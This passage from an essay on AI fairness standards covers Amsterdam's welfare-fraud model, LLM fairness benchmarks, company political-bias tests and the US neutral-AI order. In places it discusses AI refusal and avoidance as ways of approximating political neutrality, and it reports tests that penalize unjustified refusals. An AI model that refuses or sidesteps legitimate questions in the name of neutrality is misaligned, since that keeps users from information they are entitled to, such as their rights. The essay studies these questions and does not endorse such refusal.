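The first model failed the city's test, so the city reweighted the training data. Among past applications that had needed investigating, it gave more weight to those from people with Western nationalities and less to those from people with non-Western nationalities. It did the reverse among applications that had not needed investigating. This weakened the link the model had learned between nationality and suspicion. The table combines Lighthouse Reports' findings with those in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s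 High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

| Stage | Whom it wrongly flagged more often, by nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch applicants | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch applicants, by 30%; non-Western nationals, almost twice as often | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | Almost no difference | Men, about as before |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch applicants | Women, by 22% |

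The model's false positive rate was already higher for full-time parents than for other people, and reweighting to correct for nationality widened that gap. The city had not checked for this. *Polycentrism, not polemics* (2025) argues that such problems are typical, because a correction that helps one group shifts burdens among many others. Since courts are used to weighing one side against another, the paper recommends that designers assess these effects in advance and answer for them afterwards.

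During the pilot in spring and summer 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model. Lighthouse Reports found that the model mostly led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. The share of such applications had been far higher in the training data than in real life, so the city had probably set the cut-off too low. That was easy to fix, but it did not explain why the bias had changed direction.

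According to the city's own, less critical account on openresearch.amsterdam, the model seemed to perform better than the old method, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. Chance could explain some of the reversal. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would mean that only about 18 more women than men were wrongly flagged, which could easily happen by chance. If the men's rate were 30%, the same relative gap would be hard to attribute to chance.

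In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not be sure that the model did not discriminate. The city council agreed the following April. By the city's estimate, the project cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for consultants. Caseworkers went back to choosing whom to investigate, although the city had found that they too wrongly flagged women and Dutch citizens more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, said that returning to the old process was also a decision, and that the process had its own biases. The city might have had reason to continue if the standard had been to do better than caseworkers. But it could no longer compare the two, because the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot.

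A council of welfare recipients and their advocates had opposed the project since March 2022. They thought it was disproportionate to process everyone's data when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. After their criticism, the city removed age from the model but went ahead with the project. The council mainly objected to using such a system at all, and equal error rates would not have resolved that objection.

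### Choosing the standard before the test

Amsterdam's experience is a good reply to the objection that organizations can choose whichever measure suits them. The city chose its measure before the pilot, because of the harm that needless investigations do. *Researchworthiness*, Smart Check's public entry in the Algorithm Register, stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost every sensitive characteristic. Critics could therefore compare the city's claim with the results. A flowchart for choosing measures could make the same kind of check possible if an organization published its answers before testing.

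A company may know in advance which measure it will pass, as lenders often do with calibration, so someone other than the developer needs the power to reject the choice of measure. A regulator could require hiring companies to report several measures and let them argue in advance about which one should decide. A company that failed a measure would then have to explain why that measure mattered less, instead of leaving it out.

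Outsiders also need access to the data, whichever kind of standard applies. Privacy law prevented Amsterdam from handing over individual records. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how journalists instead sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned the totals. Other governments could copy this arrangement, but auditors would have to trust the officials, and Amsterdam could not fully reproduce its own earlier results.

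New York's failures are weak evidence against fixed numbers, because New York let employers decide whether the law applied to them and hardly checked their audits. Amsterdam's record is also weak evidence for contextual standards, because Amsterdam was unusually willing to publish bad news. A fair comparison would test both kinds of standard with the same data access, inspectors and penalties.

Researchers could build hiring tools, some with known faults, and give copies to auditors working under three sets of rules. The first would set the same minimum impact ratio for every job. The second would let the employer choose a measure suited to the job but require it to publish the measure, the groups and its reasons before testing. The third would let the employer choose a measure after seeing the results. Some tools should have faults that an overall impact ratio would miss, such as a gap in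 only one job, and others should be sound but fail the ratio for innocent reasons. To keep the test fair, the researchers should plant only faults that supporters of fixed standards and supporters of context-dependent standards both condemn.

The researchers would then count how many faulty tools passed and how many sound ones failed. If auditors did about as well under the second set of rules as under the first, and much worse under the third, the problem would be choosing standards late, not letting them vary. If the second set let through many more faulty tools than the first, regulators would have a strong reason to prefer a fixed number, even one that sometimes measured the wrong thing. The researchers would also need to repeat the comparison with real employers, who can hide data and have money at stake.

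## Systems used in many settings at once

A hospital, a law firm and a political campaign can all use the same large language model (LLM), a program that is trained on large amounts of text and answers requests in ordinary language. One person might ask it about a rash, a dispute with a landlord and a coming election, then have it send emails for them. If the standard for judging bias depends on the setting, the model has to meet a different one for each of these uses. It should be possible to state a single standard for all settings, if there is one, and test the model against it.

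### Measures designed for a single task

Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, argue that no general-purpose model can be fair by the measures developed for systems with one job. One of those measures requires a system to ignore traits such as sex. A bank can at least delete the column for sex from its loan records, but ordinary text has no such column. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a sentence about Alice, who had an easy trip to South America because she grew up in Portugal. Deleting her origin would also delete the reason the trip was easy and the hint that she went to Brazil. LLMs can also guess people's age, sex and location from what they write on Reddit, so deleting explicit mentions would not be enough.

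Comparing error rates between groups requires a definite population and a definite outcome. COMPAS had both in Broward County, but the text an LLM learns from is not a sample of defendants, borrowers or patients. Anthis and colleagues cite a proof that no nontrivial model can be fair for every population it might serve. The traits a model should ignore also vary by setting, and removing information about every trait that is sensitive in some setting would leave a model of little use for anything. A lender should not use an applicant's sex, but a doctor often has to consider a patient's, and someone who wants help with an email about sexism at work needs a model that can take sex into account.

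Another measure concerns the people who produce information. A search engine can treat San Francisco's coffee shops fairly by giving each a reasonable share of attention. But an LLM asked how to roast coffee can answer from what it learned on many websites without sending the reader to any of them, so the sites get equal exposure only because they all get none.

Developers often combine several models, and two fair models can make an unfair system. Suppose an employer uses one model to pick applicants with the right skills and another to pick those who write well, and interviews only the people both models pick. If 100 men and 100 women apply, each model might pick 50 of each. But if both models pick the same 40 men and only 10 of the same women, the employer interviews four times as many men as women.

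These arguments show that nobody can certify a model as fair for every use, but a particular use may still be fair and easy to test. A bank that has an LLM score loan applicants can record who repays and check whether the scores are calibrated. Hedden could therefore apply calibration to every use that involves prediction. But most requests to an LLM involve no prediction, which is a greater difficulty for that view. Calibration doesn't apply to a cover letter or a summary of a quarrel, because neither has a later outcome to compare it with.

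Anthis and colleagues recommend testing models in particular uses and having developers share data on how people use them. Since there are too many uses to test by hand, they suggest AI could help with the testing. They also think models may eventually be able to follow a general instruction to be fair in whatever way the context requires. That would work only if a model could tell which differences between people matter in each context.

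### When groups should get different answers

Most fairness tests for LLMs change the group mentioned in a question and check that the answer stays the same. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 benchmarks (sets of test questions) and found that 32 worked this way. A model that ignored race and sex would score perfectly on those 32, but it would also make mistakes, since American conscription law, for example, applies only to men. In January 2025, Google's Gemini suggested Benedict Cumberbatch for the role of the last emperor of China after a user asked it to avoid stereotypes.

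Wang and colleagues built eight benchmarks to test whether models recognize differences that matter. Four are descriptive, with answers that depend on facts, and four are normative, with answers that depend on values Wang and colleagues state openly. They left out a third type, common in earlier work, that measures which words a model associates with which groups. A model that associates women with shopping may be repeating a stereotype, but it also needs that association to recognize the stereotype.

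| Topic | Type | What the model should recognize |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | Descriptive | Which of two countries has the larger share of Christians or Muslims |
| Occupations | Descriptive | Which groups are overrepresented in a particular American job |
| Law | Descriptive | A shop that bans headwear can refuse to allow a baseball cap more easily than a hijab |
| Asylum | Descriptive | Protestants from Mexico have a better claim of religious persecution than Catholics |
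| Assumptions | Normative | Assuming that a man did not understand a discussion is more harmful if he uses a wheelchair |
| Offensive remarks | Normative | A remark is more harmful if it repeats a stereotype about a marginalized group |
| Recruitment | Normative | Employers should try harder to recruit Black management analysts, who are underrepresented |
| Cultural appropriation | Normative | A white American should not wear a war bonnet to win a costume prize, but a Lakota person may |

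Each benchmark has 2,000 questions. In half of them the groups differ in a way that matters, and in the other half they do not, as in a question about who may wear a tiara to a costume party, where the answer is anyone.

Wang and colleagues use two scores. Difference awareness is the share of questions in the first half for which the model picks the right group. Contextual awareness is the number of those correct answers divided by the sum of that number and the number of times the model wrongly singles out a group in the second half. A model that picks the right group in all 1,000 questions where the groups differ, but also singles one out in all 1,000 where they do not, scores 1 for difference awareness and 1,000 ÷ 2,000 = 0.5 for contextual awareness. A model that picks the right group only 100 times and never wrongly singles one out scores 0.1 for difference awareness and 1 for contextual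 awareness. Random guessing scores a third on both.

### What the models did

Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024, two each from the Llama 3.1, Mistral, Gemma 2, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 families. The smaller Gemma model and GPT-4o did best on two popular older benchmarks, with scores between 0.95 and 1. On the new benchmarks, the same two models rarely scored above 0.75 on either measure.

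Models that did better on a broad test of knowledge also had better contextual awareness, but not better difference awareness. Companies have since replaced all ten models with much more capable ones. If the pattern held, the newer models should be better at telling the two kinds of question apart, but they may still fail to name a group when they should.

Developers sometimes try to reduce bias by adding an instruction to the model's prompt. Wang and colleagues tested four such instructions on three of the larger models, and nearly every one lowered difference awareness. The effect was largest on the normative benchmarks, but the instructions also led models to replace correct factual answers with wrong ones. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then answer that neither sex was. The asylum questions were an exception, perhaps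 because the instructions made models more likely to grant one group's claim instead of denying both.

One of the four instructions stated that the law forbade considering any protected characteristic and that the model should answer as if it had seen none. A model that then failed to distinguish between a hijab and a baseball cap was arguably following the instruction. Another instruction was only to give an unbiased answer that did not rely on stereotypes. Employment statistics are not stereotypes, so a model that got them wrong after this instruction had misinterpreted what it means to be unbiased.

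Wang and colleagues also tried instructions that encouraged models to recognize differences. The instructions raised difference awareness on the normative benchmarks but generally lowered contextual awareness, because the models also began to distinguish between groups when they shouldn't. A one-sentence instruction can therefore make a model more or less likely to distinguish between groups, but probably can't teach it when to do so.

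A single standard of accuracy covers the descriptive questions about both conscription and hiring. The right answers differ because the law differs, so the descriptive results do not show that the standard of fairness varies. The normative benchmarks do require moral principles, and people disagree about those. Someone who opposes race-conscious recruitment would mark the recruitment questions differently, so a low score there may reflect disagreement with Wang and colleagues rather than a failure to notice the context. Wang and colleagues accept this, and advise people to use the benchmarks that match their own values instead of averaging all eight. The benchmarks also cover fewer situations than their size suggests. The legal questions come from 66 situations, each reworded about 15 times.

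### How two companies measure political bias

Political neutrality seems like a standard that could apply to a model in every setting, since few people want a chatbot to favour one party, whether they are asking about health insurance or writing a school essay. OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias in late 2025, but the companies define such bias differently.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. Another model scores each answer from 0 to 1 for five faults:

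- dismissing the user's political view
- amplifying it
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side when the user has not asked for that
- refusing to discuss politics without good reason

Of the models tested, o3 had the worst average score, 0.138. GPT-4o scored 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Even the answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity scored above zero. Charged liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did.

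OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias. The estimate covers all responses, including those about recipes and spreadsheets. If one response in 1,000 concerned politics, up to a tenth of the political responses could be biased without the overall rate exceeding 0.01%.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares a model's answers to paired prompts that request the same kind of help for opposite political sides, such as an essay for a Democratic health policy and one for a Republican policy. A model is even-handed on a pair if its two answers are similarly helpful, detailed and well supported. Across 1,350 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97%, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%. Anthropic separately measured how often models refused and how often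 they acknowledged opposing views, which Opus 4.1 did in 46% of its answers and Llama 4 in 31%.

A chatbot that enthusiastically adopted the politics of whoever was talking to it could do well on one test, because its paired answers might be equally helpful, and badly on the other, because OpenAI would penalize it for amplifying users' views. Asking for equally strong evidence on both sides is also a problem when one side has stronger evidence, because a model could then pass the comparison only by overstating one case or understating the other.

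The rankings also depend on how the companies ran the tests. Claude's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation, asks for even-handedness. Anthropic tested Claude with this prompt but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without one. Anthropic acknowledges that such instructions can make an appreciable difference, so GPT-5's lower score may be partly due to not having them.

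Both companies used their own models as graders. Anthropic checked its grader against GPT-5, and the two agreed on even-handedness for 92% of pairs, compared with 85% for human raters in a similar exercise. Graders that agree can still share a mistake. These two also sometimes applied different standards. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes counted a pair as even-handed when one answer was polite and neutral but did not do what the user asked. The disagreement affected Llama 4's score most.

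Other definitions give less reassuring results. The Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research by the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors that measures bias by what users perceive. Users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models, though a small change to the prompt made many models seem more neutral. A Taiwanese news article, 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), reports a Washington Post analysis of how newer models responded on about 29 sensitive issues. GPT-5.5 gave purely left-leaning arguments on almost all of them. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a left-leaning view 43% of the time and both sides 47% of the time, and never gave only a right-leaning view.

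These results do not contradict the companies' own, because a model can write equally good essays for both parties on request and still lean left in answer to open questions. Whether that leaning is a bias depends partly on the questions. If the evidence strongly supports one answer, a model that gives only that answer is accurate, even if one party prefers it.

### The American order on neutral AI

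The US government requires the LLMs it buys to be neutral. President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), limits agencies to models that follow two principles. The first is truth-seeking, which includes historical accuracy and acknowledging uncertainty. The second is ideological neutrality, which requires models to be nonpartisan tools that don't favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

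One of the order's examples is an AI model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders in pictures. Wang and colleagues begin with a similar failure, Gemini's pictures of racially diverse Nazis. People who disagree about politics can agree that these pictures are wrong, because they misrepresent history.

The two standards are less likely to be compatible on recruitment. Wang and colleagues count it as correct to say that employers should try harder to recruit Black management analysts. The order lists systemic racism and unconscious bias among the concepts of DEI, so a developer who deliberately trained a model to give that answer might violate it. But training a model to deny that employers need to try harder would also build in a political judgment. The order gives an example of dogma from only one political side, and a later president could give a different one.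 The order applies to every model an agency buys, but what counts as ideological depends on who interprets it.

The exception for visible judgments makes the order less demanding, and in effect it sets a standard of openness as much as neutrality. Vendors can meet the neutrality principle by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications or test results, so a developer could keep some ideological judgments and tell users about them.

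The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) explains how agencies should apply the order. Agencies must obtain a usage policy, documentation about the model, guidance for users and a way for users to report biased answers. Depending on how they plan to use the model, they may ask for more, such as the vendor's own bias tests. According to the guidance, truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality in a tool that summarizes cyberattacks. A fixed standard allows this variation, since the neutrality principle still applies to the tool even though summaries of cyberattacks seldom raise questions of neutrality.

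In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) objects that the guidance lets vendors evaluate themselves and requires agencies to revise existing contracts only where practicable. Hickok's organization joined others in complaining that xAI's model Grok was neither objective nor neutral. They cited outputs that claimed a "white genocide" in South Africa and appeared to question the Holocaust's death toll. The government nevertheless kept expanding its use of Grok. If agencies do not apply the principles to a model they already use, they can end up holding vendors to different standards under the same wording.

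The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the government, spent part of 2026 turning the principles into contract terms. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to its draft (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). An industry group argued that LLMs produce probable answers and can't be perfectly accurate, and asked for a requirement to make commercially reasonable efforts instead. The agency issued a policy for new contracts that incorporated some of the public comments (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*), and the rules took effect on 19 October (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). The Pentagon issued its own purchasing guidance in support of the order the same month (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on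 AI procurements*).

### Whether a model can be neutral

Fisher, Appel and colleagues argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) that no model can be completely neutral. A moderate answer is itself a political position, and saying nothing tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Valuing neutrality also involves valuing things like tolerance, which not everyone does. Even if a developer found a neutral policy, nobody could fully verify that it was neutral, because its effects are uncertain and outsiders cannot see the developer's intentions.

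These arguments rule out a neutrality that depends on no values, but a system could still follow a particular rule, such as giving supporters of both parties the same quality of help. Fisher and colleagues concede that some limited forms of neutrality may be possible for people who accept the values behind them. They borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality comes in degrees, and propose eight ways to approximate neutrality.

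| Approximation | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer |
| Avoidance | It gives related information without answering directly |
| Reasonable pluralism | It presents all the reasonable views |
| Output transparency | It takes a side but labels the answer as biased |
| Uniform neutrality | It treats users and comparable topics alike |
| Reflective neutrality | It mirrors each user's own politics |
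| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's general leanings |
| Neutrality through diversity | Users can choose among models with different leanings |

Some of these approximations of neutrality conflict. Suppose a socialist and a libertarian both ask whether their city should cap rents. Uniform neutrality requires the model to give them the same answer, while reflective neutrality requires different answers. Each approximation also has drawbacks. For example, presenting every view can make a weak one look as credible as a strong one, and refusing to answer can keep people from learning their rights.

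Fisher and colleagues recommend different approximations of political neutrality for different situations. In their test, they wanted models to answer questions about voting directly, present several views on political controversies and refuse harmful requests. GPT-4o came closest, giving several views on 99.3% of questions that asked for political opinions, while the Chinese model R1 took a side without saying so on about 21% of them. The researchers used GPT-4o to classify the answers, and a check by human raters found 75% agreement, so small differences between models mean little.

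A single principle, that a model should help people make up their own minds, could explain much of the variation in the standard across kinds of question. Someone who wants to know where to vote needs an address, while someone deciding how to vote needs arguments from more than one side. The principle does not show which questions are controversial and which people should regard as settled, and that is the harder problem. Fisher and colleagues wanted direct answers about the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which include a right to seek asylum and a right to social security, but many voters would call those political questions.

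### Judging an assistant by its role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes judging an AI system by the norms of its role. A system with one task should meet the criteria for that task, and a general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant, which differs from both doing whatever the user prefers and satisfying all of human morality. On this view, developers already train models partly in this way, because people who rate answers for harmlessness are applying a criterion rather than choosing the answer they would most like to receive. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) takes up the related idea of appropriateness. For example, a joke that suits a comedy script may be wrong in a letter to a bereaved customer.

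The proposal helps explain why one model may write a rousing speech for a candidate and a balanced account of the election for a school. A speechwriter's role allows partisanship but a teacher's does not, much as Kelly's judge must keep an open mind about the defendant while a witness need not. Similarly, Anthropic already lets businesses that build their own products on Claude configure it to reflect their own perspectives, within the company's usage rules.

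But someone has to define the role. Suppose a bank offers customers an assistant and instructs it to recommend the bank's own loans. Steering a customer towards a loan that costs $300 more than a rival's may be acceptable if the assistant is a salesperson, but it is biased if the assistant is an adviser. The bank has an interest in defining the role as sales, while the customer has an interest in defining it as advice, and the word "assistant" could describe either role.

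One answer is to judge the system by the role that customers would reasonably think it had. The bank could then use a sales assistant if it clearly labelled it as one. This resembles the order's exception for judgments that users can readily see. The answer works less well when the system affects people who never see the label. For example, a landlord might openly define an assistant's role as finding tenants from one ethnic group. Even if the assistant performed that role perfectly, the people it excluded would still have a complaint. Role-based standards therefore need limits that do not come from the role, just as purpose-based standards need limits that do not come from the purpose.

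Courts and professional bodies, not just employers, define the duties of established professions, so a hospital cannot release its doctors from the duty of confidentiality by rewriting their job descriptions. A general-purpose assistant does some of the work of a doctor, a lawyer and a friend, whose norms conflict. For example, a friend may tell someone to apologize when a lawyer would argue that person's case.

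### When the setting is unclear

A model can apply the norms of a role only if it can work out which role it is in, and older results give reason to doubt that it can. Fisher and colleagues wanted direct answers to questions about universal rights, but in their test Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several views on 69% of them. They also wanted models to discuss conspiracy theories with curious people but refuse people trying to spread them. A model has to infer the user's purpose from the wording, but how polite or blunt a request is doesn't reliably show whether it comes from a propagandist or a historian. Wang and colleagues found that contextual awareness rises with capability, which suggests that current models would do better, but no model can recover facts that the user has left out.

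Suppose a manager asks which of two projects to give a pregnant employee, but doesn't say how the projects differ. Her pregnancy is relevant to her safety if one project involves toxic solvents, but it should play no part in the decision if the only difference is that one project leads to promotion.

One way to respond is to apply Long's principle of weighing errors by their harm. Suppose that ignoring the pregnancy when it matters for safety does 20 units of harm, and that taking it into account when it doesn't matter does 4. The model should then take it into account if the chance of a safety issue is above 4/(4 + 20), or about 17%. At a chance of 20%, taking it into account has an expected harm of 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, and ignoring it has an expected harm of 0.2 × 20 = 4. But if asking the manager about the projects does only half a unit of harm in lost time, asking is better than either.

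A model could often do even better by giving a conditional answer that tells the manager to consider the pregnancy when deciding about exposure to solvents and disregard it when deciding about promotion. Someone who thinks that safety and promotion fall under different principles can accept all of this. But until a model knows its setting, it needs a rule that does not depend on the setting.

Agents make the problem harder because they act in several settings during one task and may have nobody to ask. Someone on sick leave with depression might tell an agent to book therapy, let their employer know when they will be back and apply for a loan. The therapist needs the diagnosis. The employer may need only the date, and under Nissenbaum's norms for sharing information, the lender should not learn about the illness from the therapy booking. Sharing everything with all three would expose the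 person to discrimination, but the therapist could not prepare if the agent shared nothing. The agent's designers could give it one instruction for every message, to tell each recipient only what that recipient needs, but the agent would still have to know what therapists, employers and lenders are entitled to ask.
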